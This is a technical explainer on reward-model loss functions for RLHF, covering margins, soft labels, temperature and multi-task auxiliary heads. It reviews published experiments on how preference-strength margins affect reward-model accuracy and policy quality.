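The push is 1 while the gap is below m and 0 above it. For gaps between −m and m, the expected loss is m − (2p − 1)Δ, which falls linearly as the gap grows when p is above one half. Beyond m, only the people who prefer B contribute to the expected loss, and it rises again. The best gap is therefore m whether the majority is 51% or 99%. If people are evenly divided, every gap between −m and m is equally good.

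Margin mean squared error penalises any difference from m:

loss = (Δ − m)², push = 2(m − Δ)

Squared-error loss narrows the score gap Δ whenever it exceeds the margin m, even on correctly ranked pairs. If annotators prefer the first response with probability p, the expected loss is p(Δ − m)² + (1 − p)(Δ + m)², which is lowest at Δ = (2p − 1)m. A 75% majority therefore produces a gap of half the margin. Unlike hinge loss, squared error preserves the strength of the preference, though the gap varies linearly with p, from −m to m.

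### Temperature and softer labels

Dividing the gap by a temperature T during training gives

loss = −log σ(Δ/T), push = (1 − σ(Δ/T)) / T

If the training loss divides the score gap Δ by a temperature T, the best gap becomes T · ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.75, T = 2 doubles it from 1.10 to 2.20. Unlike temperature scaling after training, this widens the gaps, because the network learns larger ones to offset the division. The correct probabilities are then σ(Δ/T). GRPO's normalization cancels this uniform stretch, but not the uneven stretch that an offset in the loss produces.

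Soft labels replace the certainty that the chosen response is better with a probability q:

loss = −q · log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−Δ), push = q − σ(Δ)

If three of four annotators prefer A, a team can train on the pair once with a soft label of q = 0.75, and the loss is lowest when A scores 1.10 higher than the other response. Once the model becomes more confident than the label, training narrows the gap.

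A soft label differs from an offset or a weight when preferences are strong. If everyone prefers A and calls it much better, the ideal gap under the plain loss is infinite. An offset or weight of 3 increases the gradient that widens the gap, but the ideal gap is still infinite. With a soft label of 0.95, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94, so training stops widening the gap there.

Label smoothing applies the same softening to every pair. In the version that Wang, Zheng and colleagues use, the chosen response gets a target of 1 − α and the rejected one α. The model then learns the probability

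σ(Δ) = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.75, this is 0.70 and the gap is 0.85. Even if everyone agrees, the gap can't exceed ln 9 = 2.20. (Another convention divides α equally between the two responses, in which case α = 0.1 gives a gap of 0.97.)

Smoothing prevents extreme scores, but it doesn't undo the effect of labelling errors. Suppose that 90% of people really prefer A and that 10% of labels are reversed. 82% of the labels then favour A, and smoothing reduces this to 76%. The labelling errors and the smoothing both move the prediction towards 50%.

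### The best gaps compared

For each loss, the table gives the ideal gap when 75% of people prefer A and the probability σ(Δ) a reader would normally infer from the scores. The last column gives the ideal gap when 60% prefer A.

| Loss | Gap at p = 0.75 | Implied probability | Gap at p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 1.10 | 75% | 0.41 |
| Weight, any w | 1.10 | 75% | 0.41 |
| Soft label equal to p | 1.10 | 75% | 0.41 |
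| Offset, m = 1 | 1.78 | 86% | 0.73 |
| Offset, m = 3 | 3.69 | 98% | 2.32 |
| Hinge, m = 1 | 1.00 | 73% | 1.00 |
| Hinge, m = 3 | 3.00 | 95% | 3.00 |
| Margin MSE, m = 1 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.20 |
| Margin MSE, m = 3 | 1.50 | 82% | 0.60 |
| Temperature, T = 2 | 2.20 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.85 | 70% | 0.32 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.15 |

Hinge loss with m = 1 would imply 73% for any majority, so it looks nearly calibrated in the third column only by coincidence.

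An offset gives up calibration in exchange for wider separation, but the information about p is still there. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) proves that a smooth loss of this kind has only one consistent way to turn a score into a probability. For the offset loss the conversion is

P(A preferred) = σ(m + Δ) / [ σ(m + Δ) + σ(m − Δ) ]

A gap of 1.78 with m = 1 gives the correct probability, 0.942 / (0.942 + 0.314) = 0.75. The conversion requires knowing m. If the margin varied with annotators' ratings during training, m is unknown for a pair of unrated responses.

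Hinge loss has no such conversion. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Mey and Loog, 2019) shows that it is therefore suitable for classification but not for estimating probabilities. A very large offset has almost the same effect. With m = 10, the ideal gaps for 60% and 75% majorities are 9.31 and 10.69, so the second is only 1.15 times as wide as the first, compared with 2.7 times under the plain loss.

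### Fitting several pairs with one score each

These calculations treat each pair separately, but a reward model gives each response a single score. Suppose that 75% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer A to C. Scores of 2.20, 1.10 and 0 for A, B and C minimize the plain loss on all three pairs.

With an offset of 1, no scores can give all three pairs their ideal gaps. Those gaps are 1.78 for A over B, 1.78 for B over C and 3.10 for A over C, but the first two add up to 3.56. If the three pairs are equally common, the best compromise is two gaps of 1.67 and one of 3.34. Even the correct conversion from gaps to probabilities then gives 73% for the smaller gaps and 92% for the larger one, instead of 75% and 90%.

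Squared error has the same problem, and it also makes the scores depend on the other responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues point out that under squared loss, a response's score reflects its average win rate against responses from the same pool. In the example, with m = 1, the gap between A and B is 0.43. Adding a response D that loses every comparison narrows the gap to about 0.33, even though the preferences between A and B haven't changed.

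### Why a trained network departs from the ideal

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses reward modelling as a flexible form of logistic regression that can approximate the true preference probabilities. Real training falls short of this because the data, network and number of steps are limited.

Most pairs have only one label, so a network that memorises its labels treats every pair as if all annotators would agree on it. Tang and colleagues note that the logistic loss then keeps widening the score gaps without limit, while hinge loss stops once a gap reaches the margin. Stopping training early limits this widening. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained their Bradley–Terry models for a single epoch (one pass through the data) because longer training overfitted.

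If training stops early, a gap may also never reach its target, so the size of the push matters too. Suppose A and B start with equal scores and 75% of people prefer A. The average push is 0.25 under the plain loss, 0.75 with a weight of 3 and 0.125 with a temperature of 2. After one small step of ordinary gradient descent, the weighted gap is three times the plain one, although they have the same target. The gap with a temperature of 2 is half the plain one, although its target is twice as large.

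HelpSteer2-Preference and Skywork-Reward both used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Tripling the weight of every pair therefore has almost no effect, but giving some pairs three times the weight of others still changes what the model learns.

Finally, a network may be unable to distinguish some kinds of pair. Mey and Loog prove that minimising a suitable loss recovers the true probabilities only if the model is flexible enough to represent them. Suppose a network can't distinguish two equally common kinds of pair, one with a 60% majority and the other with a 90% majority. The plain loss gives both a gap of 1.10, which corresponds to the 75% average. Giving the pairs with the 90% majority a weight of 3 raises the weighted average to 82.5% and both gaps to 1.55. Weighting doesn't change the target for a network that can fit every pair, but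 it determines which pairs a limited network fits best.

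## Where margins come from and whether they help

A margin that grows with preference strength requires some measure of that strength. Teams have asked annotators to rate it, estimated it with other reward models, and inferred it from signals such as how many annotators agree. Most tests of these margins measure only the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. In the few that also train policies, the loss that gives the most accurate reward model doesn't always give the best policy.

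### Strength ratings from annotators

Meta's Llama 2 team popularised the method in 2023. Annotators chose the better of two responses and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale. The team subtracted a margin from the score gap inside the sigmoid, with larger margins for stronger ratings. They trained three helpfulness reward models, with no margin, small margins and large margins, and compared their accuracy on Meta's own held-out comparisons.

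| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

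The small margin raised average accuracy by half a point, and the large one did no better. The biggest gain, from 79.1% to 80.7%, came on the clearly separated pairs, which the plain model already ranked most accurately. On near-ties, the large margin slightly lowered accuracy. Meta's team believed that accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for improving the chat model, but the ablation compared only reward models. Meta trained its chat policies with margin-trained reward models but had no matching policy trained with a plain one for comparison.

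The margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes, one high and one low, and the larger margin made this split more pronounced. The researchers warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards. Before running PPO, they standardised the scores, which fixes their average and spread but doesn't merge the two clusters.

Meta's Llama 3 team dropped the margin in 2024 because its benefit shrank as preference data grew. The team reported this from experience and published no figures, but it had more reason than any other group to keep the margin.

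Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared adding an offset inside the sigmoid with weighting the loss. Three to five annotators rated each pair from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. Their raw ratings agreed only moderately, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers raised kappa to 0.878 by keeping the three closest ratings for each pair, then removing pairs on which even those were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. The remaining 7,118 pairs had unusually reliable ratings, so margins might work less well with less reliable ratings.

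They used strengths of 1, 2 and 3 as offsets or weights and measured accuracy on RewardBench. They also repeated the comparison starting from a model they had trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings.

| Starting model | Plain loss | Offset | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model after training on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

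The weighted loss beat the plain loss both times, by 1.2 points and 1.0 point. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so a score near 92 has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone. The offset's 0.3-point gain in the second row is therefore too small to interpret. In the first row, the offset left the average unchanged but raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6% and lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 94.8%. Training first on helpfulness ratings improved the plain loss's score as much as weighting did.

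The best version of the reward model combined both techniques with a step that extrapolates the trained weights, and scored 94.1. A policy trained against it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, reached 85.0 on Arena-Hard. That result reflects the combined effect of all these choices, so it doesn't show whether a reward model trained with the weighted loss produces a better policy than one trained with the plain loss.

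A team without strength ratings can still use a loss that treats the size of the gap between two responses' scores differently. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B with eight losses on about 80,000 pairs and tested each on RewardBench. The plain Bradley–Terry loss scored highest, at 93.8, followed by the same loss with a temperature (93.7), focal loss (93.6), focal loss with an extra penalty on near-ties (93.4) and hinge loss (93.3). Margin mean squared error scored 92.3.

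Ordinary cross-entropy was the only loss that failed badly. It scored 87.6, and its accuracy on chat prompts was 74.9%, compared with 95.8% for the plain loss. Cross-entropy trains the model to score every chosen response high and every rejected one low, whatever the prompt, even though a rejected response can still be good.

The ranking of the top five losses means little. When Liu and colleagues removed training pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench and retrained with the plain loss, the model's score rose by half a point, to 94.3, which equals the difference between the plain loss and hinge loss. They trained no policies in this comparison, and they wrote that the scores of their later, higher-scoring models might reflect overfitting to the benchmark. The choice of data may also have limited how much a margin could help. Most of the pairs came from collections in which another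 reward model had picked the best and worst of five responses, so near-ties were probably rare.

### Strength estimated by reward models

Ratings of preference strength cost money, and most public datasets don't have them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues estimated preference strength from the preference labels alone. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, and estimated the strength for each pair as the gap between the two responses' scores, averaged across the ten models.

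For about a quarter of the training pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the response the annotator had rejected above the one the annotator had chosen. One such pair, two answers to a question about studying for a test, had a strength of −5.86. A pair of nearly identical clarifying questions about a running routine had a strength of 0.003. A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher than a response that supplied one.

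To check the estimates, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. They then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data, ranked by estimated strength. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The strongest tenth was useful but not the best. The model trained on it had a training loss that fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which suggests that it was learning superficial patterns.

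Different parts of the data therefore benefited from different treatments:

- Flipping the labels of the weakest pairs turned harmful data into useful data.
- On the strongest tenth, soft labels helped more than a margin did, because these pairs already had wide gaps. Soft labels and a margin together worked particularly well.
- Across the whole dataset, a margin equal to the estimated strength improved accuracy.

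A margin of this kind can be negative, and then it works as a filter. For the pair with a margin of −5.86, assuming that the margin goes inside the sigmoid, the size of the loss gradient at a reward gap of zero falls from 0.5 to 0.003. The pair has almost no influence until the model has moved towards ranking the rejected response higher.

Flipping labels harms calibration. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and the dataset contains many pairs like this with one label each. The reward models will tend to favour A. If a team then flips every minority label, all the labels favour A and the calibrated reward gap of 0.85 is no longer the target. The procedure treats careless labels and sincere minority views the same way. Ten models trained on the same labels will share many of the same mistakes.

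Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained policies using PPO with the plain reward model and with four alternatives: flipped labels, a margin, flipped labels plus a margin, and soft labels plus a margin. They left out the KL penalty to make differences between the reward models visible. Late in training, the policies trained with the plain reward model or the margin alone drifted rapidly and erratically from the starting model. The drift stayed steady with the three methods that corrected or softened suspect labels.

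GPT-4-turbo then compared the resulting policies' answers with those of the plain reward model's policy and the supervised model. All four alternatives did clearly better than the plain reward model on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on 100 ordinary requests. The margin therefore seems to have improved the answers, while the stability came from dealing with bad labels. However, most teams use a KL penalty, which might have controlled the drift anyway.

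Another proposal, by Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), needs only one reward model. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes its margin as the average score gap in the current training batch. A pair with an average gap then always gets a push of 0.5, so training doesn't slow down as the gaps widen. Every pair in a batch has the same margin, so the margin doesn't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones.

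The Act-Adaptive Margin does vary by pair. It comes from *ChARM*, in which Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train reward models for role-playing chatbots. (The similarly named CHARM, which corrects a bias towards particular language models, is a different method.) Their reward model keeps its original language-modelling layer alongside the scalar head, so it can also compute how probable it finds each response. The margin is

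M = L(rejected) − L(chosen)

where L is the ordinary language-modelling loss, the negative log-probability of the response. If the model finds the chosen response much more probable than the rejected one, M is large and the loss demands a wide score gap. If it finds the rejected response more probable, M is negative and the pair counts for less. A small additional language-modelling loss stops the model from losing its ability to judge probabilities while it learns to score.

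As written, the formula sums the loss over all tokens, so M depends on length. If both responses average a loss of 1 per token, but the rejected one has 120 tokens and the chosen one 100, M is 20. A margin that large would outweigh any real difference in quality. Averaging the loss over tokens would avoid the problem.

Fang and colleagues report large gains in agreement with human labels. The plain reward model agreed with people 56.5% of the time on whether a reply fits the character's background, compared with 65.0% for the model with the margin alone and 68.6% for the model with both the margin and the language-modelling loss. But the plain model was a weak baseline, with agreement close to chance (50.8%) on characters absent from its training data.

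A test on general data gave smaller gains. With the public dataset from Skywork-Reward and a 7-billion-parameter model, the RewardBench average was 87.4 for the plain loss, 88.2 with margins from GPT-4o, and 90.5 with the Act-Adaptive Margin. On JudgeBench, a harder test of factual and logical correctness, the averages were 66.8, 66.2 and 68.1, in the same order. With the Act-Adaptive Margin instead of the plain loss, JudgeBench accuracy fell from 85.7% to 75.0% on mathematics and rose from 59.5% to 66.7% on coding.

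The researchers then used DPO to train Qwen2.5 models on pairs that the reward models had ranked. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-playing benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 3.58 with the margin-trained reward model and 3.26 with the plain one, against 3.25 before training. On the Chinese part of the researchers' own benchmark, judged by GPT-4o, the policy scored 3.87 with the margin-trained reward model, the same as before training, and fell to 3.76 with the plain one. At 32 billion parameters, the margin version beat both the plain version and the untrained model on both benchmarks. People compared the finished system only with other companies' models, so the human evaluation doesn't test the margin.

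DPO ignores the size of the score gap, so any benefit to these policies must have come from better rankings. The experiment doesn't show how the same reward model would perform under PPO.

### Agreement between annotators and response times

Annotators also reveal the strength of a preference without rating it. They tend to answer faster and agree with each other more often when the choice is easy. These signals are hard to turn into margins because a fast annotator may spend less time on a hard choice than a slow annotator spends on an easy one.

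Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid the problem by using only the order of the signals, and only within groups where the order should be meaningful. For response times, a group contains comparisons by one annotator. The method sorts the comparisons in a group from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order with its score gaps. For two comparisons with gaps Δ₁ (stronger) and Δ₂ (weaker), the loss is the negative logarithm of

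e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1) × e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero that always ranks last, so both gaps have to be positive as well as correctly ordered. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to σ(Δ), the plain Bradley–Terry probability.

Suppose the gap is 2 for the stronger preference and 1 for the weaker. The expression is then 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the expression drops to 0.22 and the loss rises to 1.53, whereas the plain loss is the same in both cases. In the second case, the loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.76 that widens the stronger preference's gap and one of magnitude 0.55 that narrows the weaker one's. This method can therefore correct a gap that is too wide for a weak preference, whereas an offset margin can only widen gaps on the labelled side.

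In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched the plain loss with 61% to 83% of the data. But reward models trained with the real response times in MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers, did poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were too noisy, because the workers also had to rate categories and write justifications. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 0.6 points higher with stated strength ("slight" or "clear") than with the plain loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

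Agreement among the four annotators of each comparison worked much better, raising the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. All these figures are averages over 30 training runs, which makes them more reliable than most in this area. But a team can only measure agreement if it pays for several labels per pair. A team with those labels could more simply train on the share of votes as a soft label, which keeps the scores calibrated. The main comparison doesn't include that baseline, so the gain may come more from the extra information than from the ranking method.

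Part of the benefit came from the training procedure. A version that ranked comparisons in random order still beat the standard three-epoch plain model on held-out MultiPref pairs, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting. On RewardBench 2, however, only informative signals helped.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies only on small control tasks (three simulated robots and a driving scenario) and did not train a language model against their reward models. The strength signal in these tasks was the true difference in reward, which is more exact than anything an annotator could supply. Over five runs, the policies generally earned more of the task's real reward than policies trained against plain-loss reward models, but the differences often fell within the confidence intervals.

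### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues propose a new kind of label. Instead of rating a preference on a scale, the annotator sees two preferences, A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. The two can come from different prompts. The current gap of the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

Training treats Δ_weak, the reward gap for the weaker preference, as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing that preference. If the stronger preference has a gap of 0.8 and the weaker one a gap of 1.5, the gradient on the stronger gap has a magnitude of 0.67, compared with 0.31 under the plain loss. To keep training stable, the researchers cap the margin and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

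The researchers tested the method inside DPO, without a separate reward model. In DPO the score of a response is β · log(π/π_ref), so the policy itself can rank held-out pairs. A single experiment can therefore measure both ranking accuracy and the quality of the policy's writing. The researchers started from Llama-3.2-3B and trained the policies on UltraFeedback, where language models had scored every response. They derived the stronger-or-weaker labels from those scores.

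They built the comparisons in two ways. With random pairing, a preference contributes to training only when it is the stronger of the two, so strong preferences contribute more often. With balanced pairing, every preference contributes equally often, each time against a weaker one. The table shows averages over six runs. UltraRM, a larger reward model, was used to compare each policy's responses with those of plain DPO. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as judge, and its results here are adjusted for length.

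| Training loss | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Offset of 1 on every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Offset equal to the score difference | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Weight equal to the score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Preference over preference, random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |
| Preference over preference, balanced pairing | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |

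Reward model accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality. Balanced pairing raised accuracy by nearly nine points, but random pairing produced the best policy despite having the lowest accuracy in the table. Balanced pairing improved accuracy on weak preferences and reduced it on strong ones. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones, accuracy under balanced pairing didn't fall, so the gain probably came from how they sampled the comparisons.

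The results also reverse the order that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found on RewardBench, where a weight helped and an offset didn't. In this case, an offset based on the same kind of information improved the policy far more than a weight did, according to UltraRM. This may be because an offset in DPO moves the policy further from the reference model, much as a lower β would. Even the uniform offset of 1, which contains no information about preference strength, won 54.9% of comparisons. Retuning β for each loss would show how much of the remaining improvement comes from preference strength.

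The judge, UltraRM, is another reason for caution, because it was trained on UltraFeedback, the source of the margins, and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of 512 prompts. But Chittepu and colleagues report that an independent reward model ranked the policies in the same order. On AlpacaEval 2, random pairing clearly beat plain DPO, but the lead of the score-based offset was within the confidence intervals.

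A second experiment used GPT-4.1 to label which of two preferences was stronger, and trained on only 5,000 preferences. Random pairing won 62.2% of comparisons against plain DPO, and the score-based offset won 56.9%. On AlpacaEval 2 the two methods were statistically tied, at 11.1% and 10.4%, and both beat plain DPO's 7.7%. GPT-4.1's labels matched the order implied by UltraFeedback's scores 75.4% of the time. Nobody has yet shown that people find comparing two preferences easier or more reliable than using a rating scale, which was the reason for proposing the method.

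### Do wider gaps make a reward model generalise better?

Many margin losses are based on the idea from classifier theory that wide separation in training leads to fewer errors on new data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) examine when this holds for preferences. They use "margin" to mean the true score gap between two responses, implied by people's preferences, and not a number in the loss.

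A reward model ranks a pair of responses correctly whenever its error in estimating the reward gap between them is smaller than the true gap. An error of 0.8 doesn't change the order if the true gap is 2, but can reverse it if the gap is 0.5. Accuracy therefore depends on both the size of the true gaps and the estimation error.

The error depends in turn on what they call connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons pin down the scores that matter in the test. Suppose a dataset compares A with B and C with D, but never compares either of the first two with either of the last two. Adding 1 to the scores of both C and D leaves the training loss unchanged, although it can reverse the order of A and C. Connectivity in this case is zero. Formally, it is the smallest possible value of

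E[ (Δf − Δg)² ] / Var(f − g)

over all pairs of scoring functions f and g that the model could learn. The numerator is how much they disagree about gaps in the training comparisons, and the denominator is how much their scores differ on the test responses, apart from a constant for each prompt.

In an artificial task with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest gaps. Reward models trained on the new preferences were substantially more accurate when data were scarce, but the advantage shrank as the dataset grew. The Llama 3 team described a similar pattern for its margin term.

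Adding a margin to the loss only partly resembles spacing out the true scores, because wider true gaps also make the labels less noisy. With a true gap of 0.05, the better response wins 51% of comparisons, and with a gap of 0.5 it wins 62%. A margin leaves the labels as noisy as before, and widening the learned gaps doesn't correct a wrong ranking. Any improvement in accuracy has to come from some other effect of the margin, such as giving more reliable pairs more weight in training.

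The researchers also trained four small reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. Each model was a linear head on a frozen language model. They tested all four on UltraFeedback prompts, using labels from a strong reward model, but did not train any policies.

| Training dataset | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
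| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a collection of Reddit comparisons, produced the narrowest gaps but beat both safety-focused datasets by about four points. Its comparisons covered the differences between the test responses better. UltraFeedback combined wide gaps with good connectivity and did best, though its prompts also matched the test prompts. Connectivity doesn't explain everything either, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and was slightly more accurate. Four datasets are too few to establish how much each factor matters, but the results show that the width of a reward model's gaps isn't enough on its own to predict how well it will rank new responses.

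## Training the reward model on additional tasks

A reward model can also learn from labels that preference pairs don't contain, such as ratings of correctness or judgements of whether a response is safe. In multi-task training, one network learns two or more objectives at once. The tasks usually share the network's hidden states, and each has its own output layer, or head. The training loss is a weighted sum:

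loss = preference loss + λ · auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss is the second objective, and λ is its weight. Both losses change the shared layers, so the second task can improve or worsen the preference scores even if nobody uses its output head after training.

Mixing helpfulness pairs and safety pairs to train one scalar head with the same Bradley–Terry loss makes the data more varied but still gives the model only one task. Combining finished reward models, for example by averaging their scores, also differs from multi-task learning, because separately trained networks share no features. It also takes more compute, since every response has to pass through every network.

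### When sharing helps

A small estimation problem shows the trade-off. Suppose the preference data alone estimate some weight in the network with an average squared error of 1, and the second task's data give an independent estimate that is just as noisy. If the best value is the same for both tasks, averaging the two estimates cuts the error to 0.5. If the best values differ by d, the average is biased by d/2 and the error is 0.5 + d²/4. Compared with using the preference data alone, averaging is still better at d = 1, where the error is 0.75, but worse at d = 2, where it is 1.5.

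With ten times as much preference data, the error without the second task is only 0.1. Weighting the two estimates by the amount of data used for each gives an error of 0.099 at d = 1, so the second task hardly helps. Sharing should therefore help most when the tasks are closely related and preference data are scarce.

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that joint training lowers the error of both heads when the datasets are large. The proof assumes that the same shared network weights are best for both tasks, so it doesn't cover tasks that conflict.

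Conflict shows up in the gradients. If g_p and g_a are the gradients of the preference and auxiliary losses in the shared layers, a small training step of size η changes the preference loss by about

−η · ( |g_p|² + λ · g_p · g_a )

If g_p = (1, 0) and g_a = (−0.6, 0.8), the bracket is 0.4 at λ = 1, so the preference loss falls at 40% of its normal rate. At λ = 2 the bracket is −0.2, so the preference loss rises. A slower fall can limit overfitting, so held-out results are needed to tell whether it is harmful.

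### Recognising unsafe responses

Meta's annotators compared pairs of responses for safety and also recorded whether both, neither or only the preferred one was safe. *Llama 2* describes an auxiliary loss that uses these labels to train the safety reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

| Result on Meta's safety test set | Preference loss alone | With the safety loss |
|---|---|---|
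| Accuracy on all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy, only the chosen response safe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, both responses safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both responses unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe responses that score below 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |

Accuracy barely moved, but the share of unsafe responses that the threshold missed fell from 27.0% to 9.6%. The difference makes sense because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Suppose a safe response has a raw score of 1.3 and an unsafe one 0.3. The ranking is right, but σ(0.3) is 0.57, so the unsafe response passes a threshold of 0.5. Subtracting 0.8 from both scores leaves the preference loss at 0.31 and brings the unsafe response down to σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The same shift lowers a standard classification loss, −log σ(r) for a safe response and −log σ(−r) for an unsafe one, from a total of 1.10 to 0.95.

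A fixed threshold mattered to Meta because of how it combined its safety and helpfulness reward models for PPO. The policy received the safety score if the prompt was tagged for likely unsafe content or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.95 would get 0.95 if its safety score was 0.40, but 0.10 if its safety score was 0.10. At this threshold, 89% of the responses that the safety model flagged were unsafe, and the model flagged 55% of all unsafe responses.

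The ablation measured only the reward model, so it doesn't show that the policy became safer. It also didn't include a false-alarm rate at the 0.5 threshold, and recall would rise if the model scored every response lower.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A detailed answer to a dangerous request can be both helpful and unsafe, so helpfulness and safety annotators can give it opposite labels. Suppose 80% of helpfulness annotators prefer the answer to a refusal, and 80% of safety annotators prefer the refusal. If a single head is trained on equal numbers of both labels, the preferences split evenly, and the best gap between the answer's score and the refusal's is 0. Separate helpfulness and safety heads on the same network could learn gaps of 1.39 and −1.39. This removes the contradiction between labels, but the tasks may still need different features, and somebody still has to decide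 how to combine the scores.

Meta's team went further and trained two separate networks. The table gives their accuracy on each kind of test pair.

| Reward model | Safety pairs | Helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 63.2% |

On helpfulness pairs where annotators had rated one response significantly better, the safety model was 64.6% accurate, compared with 80.7% for the helpfulness model. Meta's team attributed this to the tension between helpfulness and safety, since a single model would have to both pick the better response and recognise adversarial prompts. But the helpfulness model, whose training data included some safety pairs, came within 1.7 points of the safety model on safety. These figures don't show that two separate models were necessary, because they don't include a jointly trained model for comparison.

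Meta's team trained the safety reward model on a mixture of 90% safety and harmlessness pairs and 10% helpfulness pairs. They found the 10% especially useful for accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe, where the model has to rank the responses on something other than safety. The helpfulness pairs were mixed into the training data rather than added as a second task, and the team's finding covers only the reward model's accuracy, not the performance of a policy trained with it.

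### Predicting attribute ratings

Another kind of second task is to predict how people rate a response on several attributes. HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 20,000 responses, contains human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. With one linear output w_k per attribute, the usual loss is squared error:

loss = Σ ( w_k · h − rating_k )²

If the model predicts 3.2 for helpfulness and 2.5 for correctness, and the ratings are 4 and 2, the loss is 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89. Each rating applies to a single response, so these scores have a fixed zero point.

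Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so a team has to combine the attribute scores, normally as a weighted sum. The weights can decide which response scores higher. Suppose response A gets 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, and response B gets 3 and 4. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 3.5 to 3. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for correctness, A scores higher, by 3.6 to 3.2.

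The HelpSteer2 regression models use fixed attribute weights that their developers tuned. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes how ArmoRM instead learns its weights in a second training stage. The first stage trains the network to predict the attribute ratings. The second freezes the network and the rating heads, and uses the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs to train only a gating layer, which sets the weight of each attribute. The preference loss therefore never changes the features that the attributes share.

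In SMORM, Zhang and colleagues jointly train a Bradley–Terry head and a set of attribute heads on one network. The loss is the unweighted sum of the two objectives. The preference pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets.

The attribute heads gained the most from joint training. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model, it raised their average accuracy on RewardBench from 66.0% to 79.9% when the data were 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2's ratings. With 400,000 pairs and 240,000 responses rated by GPT models, the gain was only 4.4 points, as one would expect if sharing matters less when data are plentiful. But a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gained more with the larger datasets (13.0 points) than with the smaller ones (9.6 points).

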